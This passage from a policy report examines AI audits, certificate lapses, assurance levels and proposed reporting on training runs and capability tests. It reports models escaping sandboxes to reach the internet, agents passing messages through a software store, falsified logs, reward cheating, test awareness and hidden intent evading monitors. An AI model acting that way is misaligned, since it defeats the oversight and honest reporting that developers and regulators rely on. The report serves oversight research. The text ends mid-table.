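On all three paths, however, the company under examination decides what to check, leads the work of turning those checks into limits, and runs the measuring software. ETSI requires any outside auditor to "verify or formally accept" those choices, so an auditor could accept them without testing them. The method also excludes risks that the company has chosen to accept. If a developer accepted the risk that its coding agent changes live software without approval, the measuring software would not check for it. The developer's compliant status would be accurate, but a regulator would learn nothing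 about the agent from it. ETSI does require a named person with the authority to accept risks, so somebody is answerable. An outsider should ask for the list of accepted risks along with the status.

### Matching the frequency to the rate of change

A developer could apply the method to a model in training, since the evidence ETSI lists includes training logs, settings, code and test results. But checking one system cannot reveal another that the company left off its list, such as a model in an undeclared training run. Brundage and colleagues instead start with the whole company, including its computing hardware, unreleased models and the people who make safety decisions.

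Their scheme combines yearly or half-yearly audits of governance, reviews after events such as training runs and releases, and automated monitoring of what changes fastest. The reviews would test whether the safeguards worked and the decisions were sound, and the monitoring would alert the auditors when something departed from the certified state. A lead auditor would combine the evidence, because a safety claim usually depends on all three. For example, the claim "We block requests for help with weapons" depends on a filter's current settings, on tests of the latest model, and on who may switch the filter off. Brundage and colleagues add that how often a part is checked should not depend only on how fast it changes, because a slow-changing part with a large effect on risk may deserve more frequent checks.

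Gomez and colleagues propose a similar mix but divide the work differently. They consider continuous auditing most suitable for controls around the model, such as access rights and logging, and suggest formal audits of the model's own behaviour every three or six months. That is more frequent than in other industries, where internal auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate ones every one to two years and low-risk ones every two to three. Brundage and colleagues would automate more of the behaviour checks, which matters because a formal audit of a model takes scarce specialists and can hold up a release.

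*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, supplements calendar reviews, monitoring and reviews after an event with planned challenges to a company's controls. Its version of continuous assurance does not mean rerunning every test continuously. The intervals it gives are only illustrative defaults, and the benefit of its method for allocating monitoring is still a hypothesis.

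### Certificates that lapse

Matching checks to the rate of change would achieve little if an old certificate stayed valid after the system changed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to define a material change and to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. When a material change occurs, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a new review is complete. A simpler option is a certificate that expires quickly. There are precedents in information security, where certified organisations must maintain their controls continuously, and in aviation, where a company that no longer meets the conditions of its approval must apply for an amendment.

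There is no agreement yet on what should count as a material change to an AI system. Suppose only major releases count, they come every 110 days, and each one suspends the certificate until auditors finish a review that begins that day. Gomez and colleagues give six to eight weeks for a rapid review with limited assurance, which would leave the certificate in force for 54 to 68 of every 110 days. A three-month review would leave it in force for 20. If new tools and permissions also counted, a busy developer might never hold a valid certificate, and customers would learn to ignore the lapses. If they did not count, the certificate could stay in force after the safeguards it describes were gone.

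Auditors could shorten the gap by starting before the release, at the risk that the model changes again before it ships. They could also suspend only the part of a certificate that a change affects, so that a new filter would not cast doubt on conclusions about the board. To catch changes that are each too small to matter, they could compare the current system with the one they examined, not with last week's version. Ten small extensions of an agent's permissions would then count together as a material change.

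### Four levels of assurance

Checking more often does not by itself make a conclusion trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues treat confidence separately, defining four levels based on how much the auditor can see and how much they must take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor has | What the audit can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; outside access to one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
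| 2. Moderate | Several months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems; logs, interviews and some continuous monitoring | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; policies that staff do not follow in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, extensive monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
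| 4. Very high | Permanent verification by several independent teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they judged the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible. If heavy investment began soon, the third might be ready by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, though they called both dates uncertain.

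Some obstacles are technical. At the third level, auditors need to know that the company has declared all its major training runs. This requires compute accounting with logs whose origin can be verified, and the techniques are immature. Auditors would also need to study a model closely without exposing it to theft. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested protected computing environments for this purpose, but only on small systems outside production.

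Some obstacles are organisational. The third level requires that somebody other than the audited company pay the auditor, and the industry has no such arrangement. Illinois will have developers hire their own auditors, so its yearly audit would fall short of the third level however thorough it was. The fourth level borrows from arms control verification and assumes the company is actively trying to cheat. It would probably need government involvement, security clearances, and inspectors who destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the upper levels might cost several million dollars a year, and even $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold.

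If the company chooses the metrics and supplies all the data, an automated check of the kind ETSI describes depends on the company's honesty, much as a first-level audit does, even if software updates the certificate every hour. Such a check would reveal an honest mistake sooner than a yearly second-level audit, but it would be easier for a dishonest company to manipulate. Strong assurance still requires running checks, because nobody can reach the third level without continuous monitoring.

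### Requirements that resist measurement

ETSI assumes that companies can translate the standards they select into measurable limits for any type of AI system, but much of the difficulty lies in doing so. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* notes that earlier work catalogued security metrics but paid little attention to how to derive them systematically. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) lists the gaps that can appear when companies try to document compliance with the AI Act. A company may choose a metric that does not suit its system, such as a measure of numerical error for a program that writes text. It may measure the right thing but promise only to be "better than baseline" instead of setting an absolute limit, so a poor system can pass if the baseline is worse. It may also test the system thoroughly in the laboratory but not monitor it once it is in use.

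Careful work can close these gaps, although a single threshold will rarely suit every system. For robustness, meaning reliable behaviour under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) concludes that testing tools alone are not enough and that thresholds should vary with the system, its use and the level of risk. Someone therefore has to choose and justify the threshold in each case.

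Rare disasters are harder to check continuously than common failures. A support assistant handles enough tickets for a weekly leak rate to be meaningful, but a developer that wants to know whether its model could help somebody build a biological weapon has no rate to track, because the count stays at zero until the disaster happens. The software has to measure a substitute, such as the share of test requests that a filter blocks, and a filter that does well on known requests can fail on a new one. Claims that something is absent are also hard to check. A log of declared training runs cannot establish that there were no others, and a model may fail a test only because the testers did not know how to bring out the ability.

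Measurements of people's conduct can also mislead. Software can count how many of an agent's changes a person approved and how long each approval took. A median of two seconds would strongly suggest that nobody was reading the changes, but a median of two minutes would not prove that they were being read. Auditors can learn whether a safety team can stop a release, or whether staff feel able to report bad news, mainly from interviews and past disputes. If a company sets a numerical target for such things, staff may learn to meet the target without improving the underlying conduct.

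Interviews and documents have the opposite weakness. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but attackers exploited known software vulnerabilities that it had failed to fix. An auditor reading the registers and procedures might have been satisfied, while a daily list of unfixed vulnerabilities would have shown the problem.

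### Should running checks replace periodic audits?

ETSI describes its method as "replacing static, periodic evaluations with automated, real-time conformity checks". In the press release for the specification, ETSI (2026) made the milder claim that point-in-time audits are "no longer sufficient". Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) go further in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, arguing that auditors who work through documents cannot keep up with AI agents that start, act and disappear at machine speed, and that there are too few auditors to review each system individually. They want to replace the report with a continuous signal built from many automated pass-or-fail results.

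The case for replacing a periodic audit with a running check is persuasive where a requirement has a clear metric and complete records. If software checks every change an agent makes for a recorded approval, a yearly sample of the same changes adds almost nothing. The case is much weaker for governance, rare disasters and claims that something is absent. The evidence for running checks is also thin. Lupo and colleagues scored thirteen existing frameworks and found that they relied on documents and lacked automation, but their own framework got its high score on a benchmark they had designed. They tried it out by mapping Australian government guidelines to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. This shows that the framework can organise evidence, but not that it catches more faults than an audit, and their own chain from regulation to evidence still includes an audit.

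The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has reached a similar view without proposing to abolish audits. In late 2025 it examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds used AI. APRA (2026) reported that they relied on point-in-time and sample-based checks, which it considered ill suited to systems that change and degrade, and that few had continuous monitoring. Many internal audit teams also lacked the skills to assess AI. APRA now expects continuous monitoring in proportion to the importance of each use, as well as audit and risk teams that can assess the systems independently. A company without staff who can audit an AI system is unlikely to have staff who can design a reliable automatic check of it.

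Commercial auditors make a different objection. Brown (2026) argues in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* that monitoring software is itself an unverified system, often with AI inside it, and that one unverified system cannot verify another. An independent professional must therefore, in Brown's view, first examine both the original claims about the system and the software that checks them, and do so again after any material change. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells independent audits, so Brown has an interest in this conclusion. But the support assistant's leak scanner supports the argument, because its 0.3% figure means little until somebody has measured how many leaks the scanner misses.

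ETSI requires stakeholders to approve the method before the checks start, and Brown also claims that ETSI thereby accepts the point. This is only partly right, because the stakeholders need not be independent auditors, and the self-assessment path requires no outside auditor. Brown's argument also supports a narrower task than a full audit. A reviewer has to test the metrics, the limits and the measuring tools, which Brown thinks can take weeks, but need not repeat every measurement. A developer can switch its monitoring on before the review, and managers can use the alerts from the first day, as long as nobody presents them to a regulator or customer as assurance.

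Gomez and colleagues warn that overseeing the checking tools could lead to an "infinite regress", in which every checker needs a checker. A reviewer can partly avoid this by testing the tools against known answers. For the support assistant, the reviewer would plant invented names and phone numbers in test tickets and count how many the scanner finds. This test does not require trusting another AI system, but it covers only the kinds of leak the reviewer thought to plant.

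Brundage and colleagues and Gomez and colleagues prefer to combine yearly audits with automatic monitoring. No experiment has yet shown that the combination detects more than either method alone. Yearly auditors may also come to rely on the company's dashboard and test less themselves, so that one mistaken limit causes errors in both. The combination is still the best-supported position, because interviews and automatic measurements tend to miss different things.

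Periodic review can also catch changes that the rules for re-approving ETSI's method miss. Stakeholders approve the checks again when the system, its data or the requirements change significantly, but the world can change while all of these stay the same. Attackers may find a new way around a filter, or customers may start including a new kind of identity number in their tickets that the scanner wasn't built to recognise. The software would still report 0.3%. A review on a fixed date would give someone a reason to ask whether the limits and tools still fit, even if no alarm had gone off.

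## What reports on models in training would contain

ETSI's support assistant was already in use when its weekly checks began, but a model can cause trouble during training, before there is a product to check. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was practising a search task in an environment that was meant to have no live internet connection. It guessed that the question came from a public benchmark, found the benchmark's questions in its stored copy of the web and searched them for the answer. When that failed, it found that the server that looks up web addresses could still reach the internet and used it to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would not resume training that model, so auditors will have no finished version to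 examine.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Brundage and colleagues include training processes and the allocation of computing power among the things auditors should see, and Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to check a model's behaviour throughout its life. A weekly report with six fields would give these auditors and evaluators a starting point.

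| Field | Who produces it | How often it could change | What a competitor would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of runs | The software that assigns chips to jobs | Daily | The size of the next model and roughly when it will be ready |
| Changes to data and reward settings | Training engineers, through their version records | At every change | Much of the training recipe |
| Screening of training environments | The team that builds or buys the environments | With each new batch | Which skills the developer is working on |
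| Share of episodes monitored | The monitoring system, checked against the register | Daily | Very little |
| Behaviour tests on checkpoints | The developer's safety testers | Weekly | Little, unless the field includes scores for ability |
| Halts and their reasons | The system that stops jobs, and whoever gave the order | Within hours | Delays and security weaknesses |

### Why the finished model is not enough

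Warning signs can appear in the middle of training and be gone by the end. The best evidence comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They ran the same behaviour tests on different checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out private reasoning before it answers.

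The checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that early in this stretch, the model's reasoning mentioned being in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in 2% of its attempts at such tests. By the end the figure was 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained the model on tests of this kind. On tests of ordinary engineering ability, the figure stayed at zero. More broadly, the model reasoned more often about how somebody might score or watch its work on both kinds of test. In at least one test, this increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase there.

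One test pushed the model towards a goal and gave it readings above a permitted limit, to see whether it would falsify the log. At the last checkpoint before safety training, 54.9% of attempts contained reasoning about scoring or oversight, and the model misbehaved in 95.2% of them. In the released model the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. An auditor who saw only the released model would have found a model that kept honest records. That finding may be correct, because safety training may have taught the model to behave well for good reasons, but it may instead have taught the model to stop writing such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell these explanations apart, but someone without the checkpoints would not know there was anything to explain.

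The signs did not always fade. When the model faced an impossible coding task, reasoning about oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the same two points. In a test where a high score would lead to unwelcome consequences, such as the removal of the model's abilities, this reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A careful audit of the released model could have found both problems. The study therefore supports the modest claim that some signs can vanish. It examined only one model in depth, though it reports that newer OpenAI runs also showed more of this reasoning as training went on.

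*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) describes a similar rise outside OpenAI. OLMo 3 is an open model whose makers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. Two versions had the same training data and differed only in that the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. References to being tested appeared roughly twice as often in the later version's outputs.

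It is less clear which way awareness of a test distorts the result. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite work showing that it makes models look safer than they are. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that reasoned a great deal about testing and respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A rising rate of test awareness is therefore a reason to trust the test scores less, though it doesn't show whether they overstate or understate safety.

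### The register of runs

The register would list every run with its purpose, its start date, the computing power planned for it and the amount used so far. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes something close to the beginnings of one at OpenAI, a central service called Control Room that the company announced in November. Each research job that needs output from a model must first get an ID from Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Pretraining generates little or no model output, so its entries would probably have to come from the software that assigns chips.

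The total computation planned for a training run is especially useful to a regulator, but it is also the figure the developer would most like to hide. Suppose a run has a budget of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, has used 1.2 × 10²⁶, and is adding 10²⁵ a day. At that rate, it will finish in eight days. A regulator could use that time to ask about tests, but a competitor who saw the same figures could use them to time an announcement. A public version of the report could give broad ranges or appear after the model's release.

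The register has to include every run, because developers can move computing power between runs. In August 2026, OpenAI moved its Astra models into more secure environments after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, Astra's share of the chips fell by 59.2% and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Those figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%, but a report on Astra alone would have made this look like a large slowdown.

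The report should also record which earlier model each training run started from. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest with users about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to proceed without permission. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. If reports didn't name the earlier model, any model that came out of that training would be registered as new, with no history.

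### Changes to data and reward settings

Engineers already keep version records of the training mix and of the graders that score each attempt. These records are the most valuable to a rival, so outsiders might receive only the date, the kind of change and the share of episodes affected.

Without revealing any secrets, a developer could report the share of training episodes in which a grader could see the model's private reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. This makes misbehaviour harder to detect by monitoring the reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 accordingly keep automated graders away from the reasoning.

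Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a technical error had broken this separation, so that rewards depended partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of episodes. The figure does not show how strong the effect was, since a grader that sees the reasoning may give it little weight or may reward something harmless in it. Reading the finished model's reasoning would not settle the question either, because a model that hides its intent may write the same things as a model with nothing to hide.

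A developer working from the training plan would have missed the error and entered zero in this field, so the number has to come from the text that the graders actually received. For instance, software can search a random sample of several thousand episodes a week for passages of reasoning.

### Screening of training environments

In reinforcement learning, an environment is a task together with its tools and its grader. A faulty environment can train a model to cheat, for example by giving full marks to a program that deletes the tests it should pass. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that both agents and people review the training tasks and that graders penalise attempts to exploit them.

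Graders are only one source of faults. In the September case, the model could reach the benchmark's questions, and the address server gave it a route outside. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes models in training that used an internal software store as a message board to exchange requests and answers between attempts that OpenAI meant to keep separate. This could have happened even if the grader for each task was perfect.

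Screening before use will miss some of this. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures included problem environments that the company found only after using them in training. This reporting field should therefore give the number of environments screened, the number rejected, and the number withdrawn later, along with how many episodes had already run in the withdrawn ones. Developers would have to correct old entries, and outsiders should be more suspicious of a developer that never does so.

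### The share of episodes monitored

Monitors read a model's reasoning and actions during training and flag suspect behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol series. The company says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff will feel pressure to reduce that use, which is a good reason to publish the percentage.

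Reported monitoring coverage must include tests as well as training. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July began in internal security evaluations where the company's misbehaviour monitors were not running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. A coverage figure for training alone, however high, would not have shown this gap. When OpenAI replayed the incident with its current monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real breach of Hugging Face's systems. This was an easy test, because OpenAI ran it itself and had already improved the monitors in response to the same incident.

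"Monitored" also needs a definition, because otherwise an episode that a monitor reads only at the end counts the same as one it follows closely. For its most advanced reinforcement learning, OpenAI has a model review the record at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards gaps of at most 30 minutes between reviews, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

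Monitors that cover most of a training run can still miss problems in the episodes they check. According to Anthropic's disclosures, monitors detect about 90% of known cases of reward cheating. Suppose a run has a million episodes, the model cheats in 1% of them, and the monitors cover 98% of episodes and catch 90% of the cheating there. They would find about 8,800 of the 10,000 cases, and training may strengthen the behaviour in the other 1,200.

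The true catch rate could be lower than 90%, because that figure leaves out cases that nobody found. If "known" means found by any method during the run, the true rate is at most 90%. For example, if the monitors caught 720 of 800 known cases and everyone missed another 200, the true rate would be 72%.

### Behaviour tests on checkpoints

This field would give results from a fixed set of tests run on a checkpoint every week. The tests would measure how often the model deceives, cheats or exceeds its permissions, and how often its reasoning mentions being tested. Tests of dangerous abilities belong in a separate report. Each rate should be reported with the number of attempts. Suppose mentions of testing rise evenly from 2% to 20.6% over ten weeks of training, and testers make 500 attempts a week. They would expect about 10 mentions at the start and 19 a week later, an increase that could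 be due to chance. A week after that they would expect about 29, an increase that almost certainly would not be. Weekly tests would reveal the trend with eight weeks of training left.

OpenAI already tracks flags for misbehaviour across training steps and uses them in deciding whether to continue a run, so reporting them would mostly mean sending existing figures to someone else. Keeping the measure stable is harder. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study, o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and the researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice. Counting only the word "test" would have given a rate that was too low.

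### Halts and their reasons

A halt shows that something went wrong and how well the developer responded. OpenAI has described its halts in more detail than any other developer, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out its arrangements. A model moves from research to use by employees and then to use by the public, and needs a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Models have no live internet access during training, and OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

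OpenAI stops jobs through Control Room. Whenever a job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's ID with Control Room. Once a monitor or researcher orders a stop, Control Room blocks further requests, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, which OpenAI wants to eliminate. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the rest of the job may keep running without the model. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system, how many stops were false alarms, or any independent test results.

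The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order to stop. In the September case, monitors detected the connection within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. A faster switch would have saved almost none of that time. Since August, OpenAI's rule has been that teams should pause a run if they cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, so a useful entry would give the times of the event, the alert, the decision and the stop.

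The field should also cover deliberate pauses. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned run on hold. After the September incident, it paused its most capable models until 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The company aims to publish straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. A weekly report could list a halt sooner and add the reason later.

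### Which fields warn and which only record

Planned computing power gives a warning before a run begins, and rejected environments give one before they can affect the model. The trend in behaviour tests gives a warning while engineers can still change the run. A drop in monitoring coverage is a warning that misbehaviour might go unnoticed, though it is not evidence about the model itself. The computing power already used, the list of changes and the halts are mainly records.

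The records make the warnings easier to interpret. A fall in mentions of testing from 20% to 3% would be mildly reassuring if the list of changes showed that engineers had just added honesty training. If it showed instead that a grader had begun to see the private reasoning, the fall would suggest that the model had learned not to mention testing, and a tester should then look for misbehaviour in its actions and stop relying on its reasoning.

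Reporting a warning sign can make it less reliable. OpenAI's guidelines propose thresholds for test awareness that would block a run, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Both give developers a reason to act on a bad number, but they also give engineers under pressure a reason to train the model to lower it, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn may only make the model better at avoiding detection. It would be safer for a high rate of test awareness to trigger an investigation, and for developers to report any training that targets the measure itself.

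The following entry, including the developer and the run, is invented. Mentions of testing nearly halved during the week, but a new grader for web tasks had seen some of the model's private reasoning, and all the unmonitored episodes were also web tasks. A regulator who read these fields together would ask for the web-task transcripts before accepting the drop as an improvement.

| Field | **Invented example:** run R-114, week of 2 to 8 November 2026 |
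|---|---|
| Register | Reinforcement learning for a coding and research agent. Parent: base model B-9. Started 12 October. Planned 4 × 10²⁵ operations, used 2.3 × 10²⁵. Safety case approved 9 October |
| Data and rewards | 3 November: new grader for web tasks. 4 November: 1,200 spreadsheet tasks added. Graders saw private reasoning in 212 of 20,000 sampled episodes (1.1%), all web tasks; corrected 6 November |
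| Environments | 1,274 screened, 74 rejected. 9 older ones withdrawn after use in 31,000 episodes |
| Monitoring | 1.94 million of 2 million episodes (97%). All 60,000 unmonitored episodes were web tasks |
| Behaviour tests | Checkpoint of 7 November, 500 attempts per test. Mentions of being tested: 31 (6.2%), down from 57 (11.4%). False reports of finished work: 15 (3.0%), against 16 (3.2%) |
| Halts | One, on 5 November. Agent opened another job's storage at 14:10; alert 14:26; decision to stop 14:51; output ended 14:52. Resumed 7 November after a change to access rights |

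## What reports on capability tests would contain

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, such as breaking into a network or carrying out a piece of AI research, whereas the behaviour tests in a training report measure what it tends to do. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, some tools and a budget, and has it attempt each task several times. A program or a person grades the attempts, and the tester turns the grades into a score. Outsiders need the score because the developer has promised to add safeguards, or to stop, when its models reach a certain capability limit.

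### The fields of an entry

An entry for a capability test needs eight fields. In the invented example below, the model's score is its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in a skilled person's working hours.

| Field | **Invented example** | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | M-7, checkpoint of 30 October, refusals switched off | The result holds only for this version |
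| Reason for the test | Quarterly schedule | A test after a schedule or a release can miss changes in between |
| Tools and budget | Command line, offline copy of the web, $400 per attempt | More tools or money could raise the score |
| Attempts | 60 tasks, 5 attempts each | Rare successes show up only with repetition |
| Score and uncertainty | 21 hours (95% interval: 12 to 41) | The model may be well above or below 21 |
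| Distance from the limit | Limit 60 hours, early warning at 28 | The score means little without it |
| Known flaws | People timed only 3 of the 9 longest tasks; the model mentioned being tested in 31% of attempts | Both could distort the score |
| Dates | Tested 1 to 4 November, reported 1 December | The model may have improved since |

The number of attempts matters because a model that solves a hacking task 5% of the time will usually fail on a single try. A thief with a stolen copy could run it 50 times and would then have about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

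Small tests also give imprecise results. A model that solves 5 tasks out of 10 could have a true success rate from about 24% to 76%, while for one that solves 50 out of 100 the range is 40% to 60%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at between 5 and 66 hours. A test that imprecise could not have shown whether the model had passed a limit of 60 hours. In the invented entry, the score is below the early-warning level but the upper end of its interval is above it, which a cautious regulator would treat as a warning.

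It is hard to say how close a developer is to a limit that is defined by its consequences. One of Anthropic's limits is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company examining how close it was. Its best guess was that progress in October 2026 was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). If AI caused 80% of the extra progress, it alone would make progress roughly 1.8 times as fast, slightly short of the limit, but the range extends well past it. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most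 informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What prompts a new test

Early versions of the three best-known safety frameworks called for new tests after set increases in "effective" computing power, which rises with more efficient training methods as well as with more chips. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set the threshold at a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and in ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

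All three companies have since revised these documents. OpenAI's April 2025 version replaced the multiple with a list of situations: new frontier models, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and changes, such as a major new feature, that make an earlier report insufficient. New tools can therefore prompt a test, but only if OpenAI judges the change significant. Outside testers have no guaranteed schedule. In the wording that Charnock and colleagues collected, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible".

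Computing power is the easiest trigger to measure, but it misses a lot. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The Californian, New York and Illinois laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so most of those models fall below it if Anthropic counts operations as the laws do.

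Testing at fixed time intervals catches slow improvement, but a large jump just after a test can go unnoticed until the next one. Testing every checkpoint would catch both, but it would require many specialists and a lot of computing power, and it would still miss gains from giving an unchanged model new tools. A sensible rule is to run a small automatic test on every checkpoint, and the full set when any of the four changes is large enough or when the small test's results change sharply.

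### How fast the scores rise

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put AI ability on a scale that people can interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. They first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, to establish the length of each one. Models then attempted the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The curve has roughly this form:

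chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half for any k.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's first data set showed a doubling about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026).

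The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Developers set limits as levels, so their limits depend on the less certain measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, argues that tenfold increases in the horizon are not all equally difficult. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

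According to the title of METR's November post, these abilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is the specialist time required. Timing two specialists on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their work. In METR's January 2026 version, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR estimated the length of the rest. A second reason is that much research has no answer that a program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models have nevertheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

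Agents score lower on real work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 the success rate of its agents on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A rough extrapolation gives a 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of only 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and finds much slower growth than forecasters had projected. METR's scores are therefore a poor guide to how much work a company can hand over to agents. They are still useful for a safety limit, because an agent that succeeds half the time on a well-defined task, such as a break-in,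 can try again.

### How far below the limit a warning must sit

A limit protects nobody if the report arrives after the model has passed it, so developers need an early warning at some lower level. Suppose tests take place every I months and each report arrives L months after its test. In the worst case, a model scores just under the warning level at one test. The next test is I months later and its report arrives after another L months. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, it will by then have grown by a factor of 2^((I+L)/3.6). For the report to arrive before the model passes the limit, the warning must satisfy:

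warning level = limit / 2^((I+L)/3.6)

The formula uses the whole interval between tests because a warning has to work in the worst case, whereas the average delay in finding a fault depends on half the interval. For quarterly tests with a month's lag, the exponent is 4/3.6 and the warning must be set at about 46% of the limit.

| Schedule | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 1.8 months |
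|---|---|---|---|
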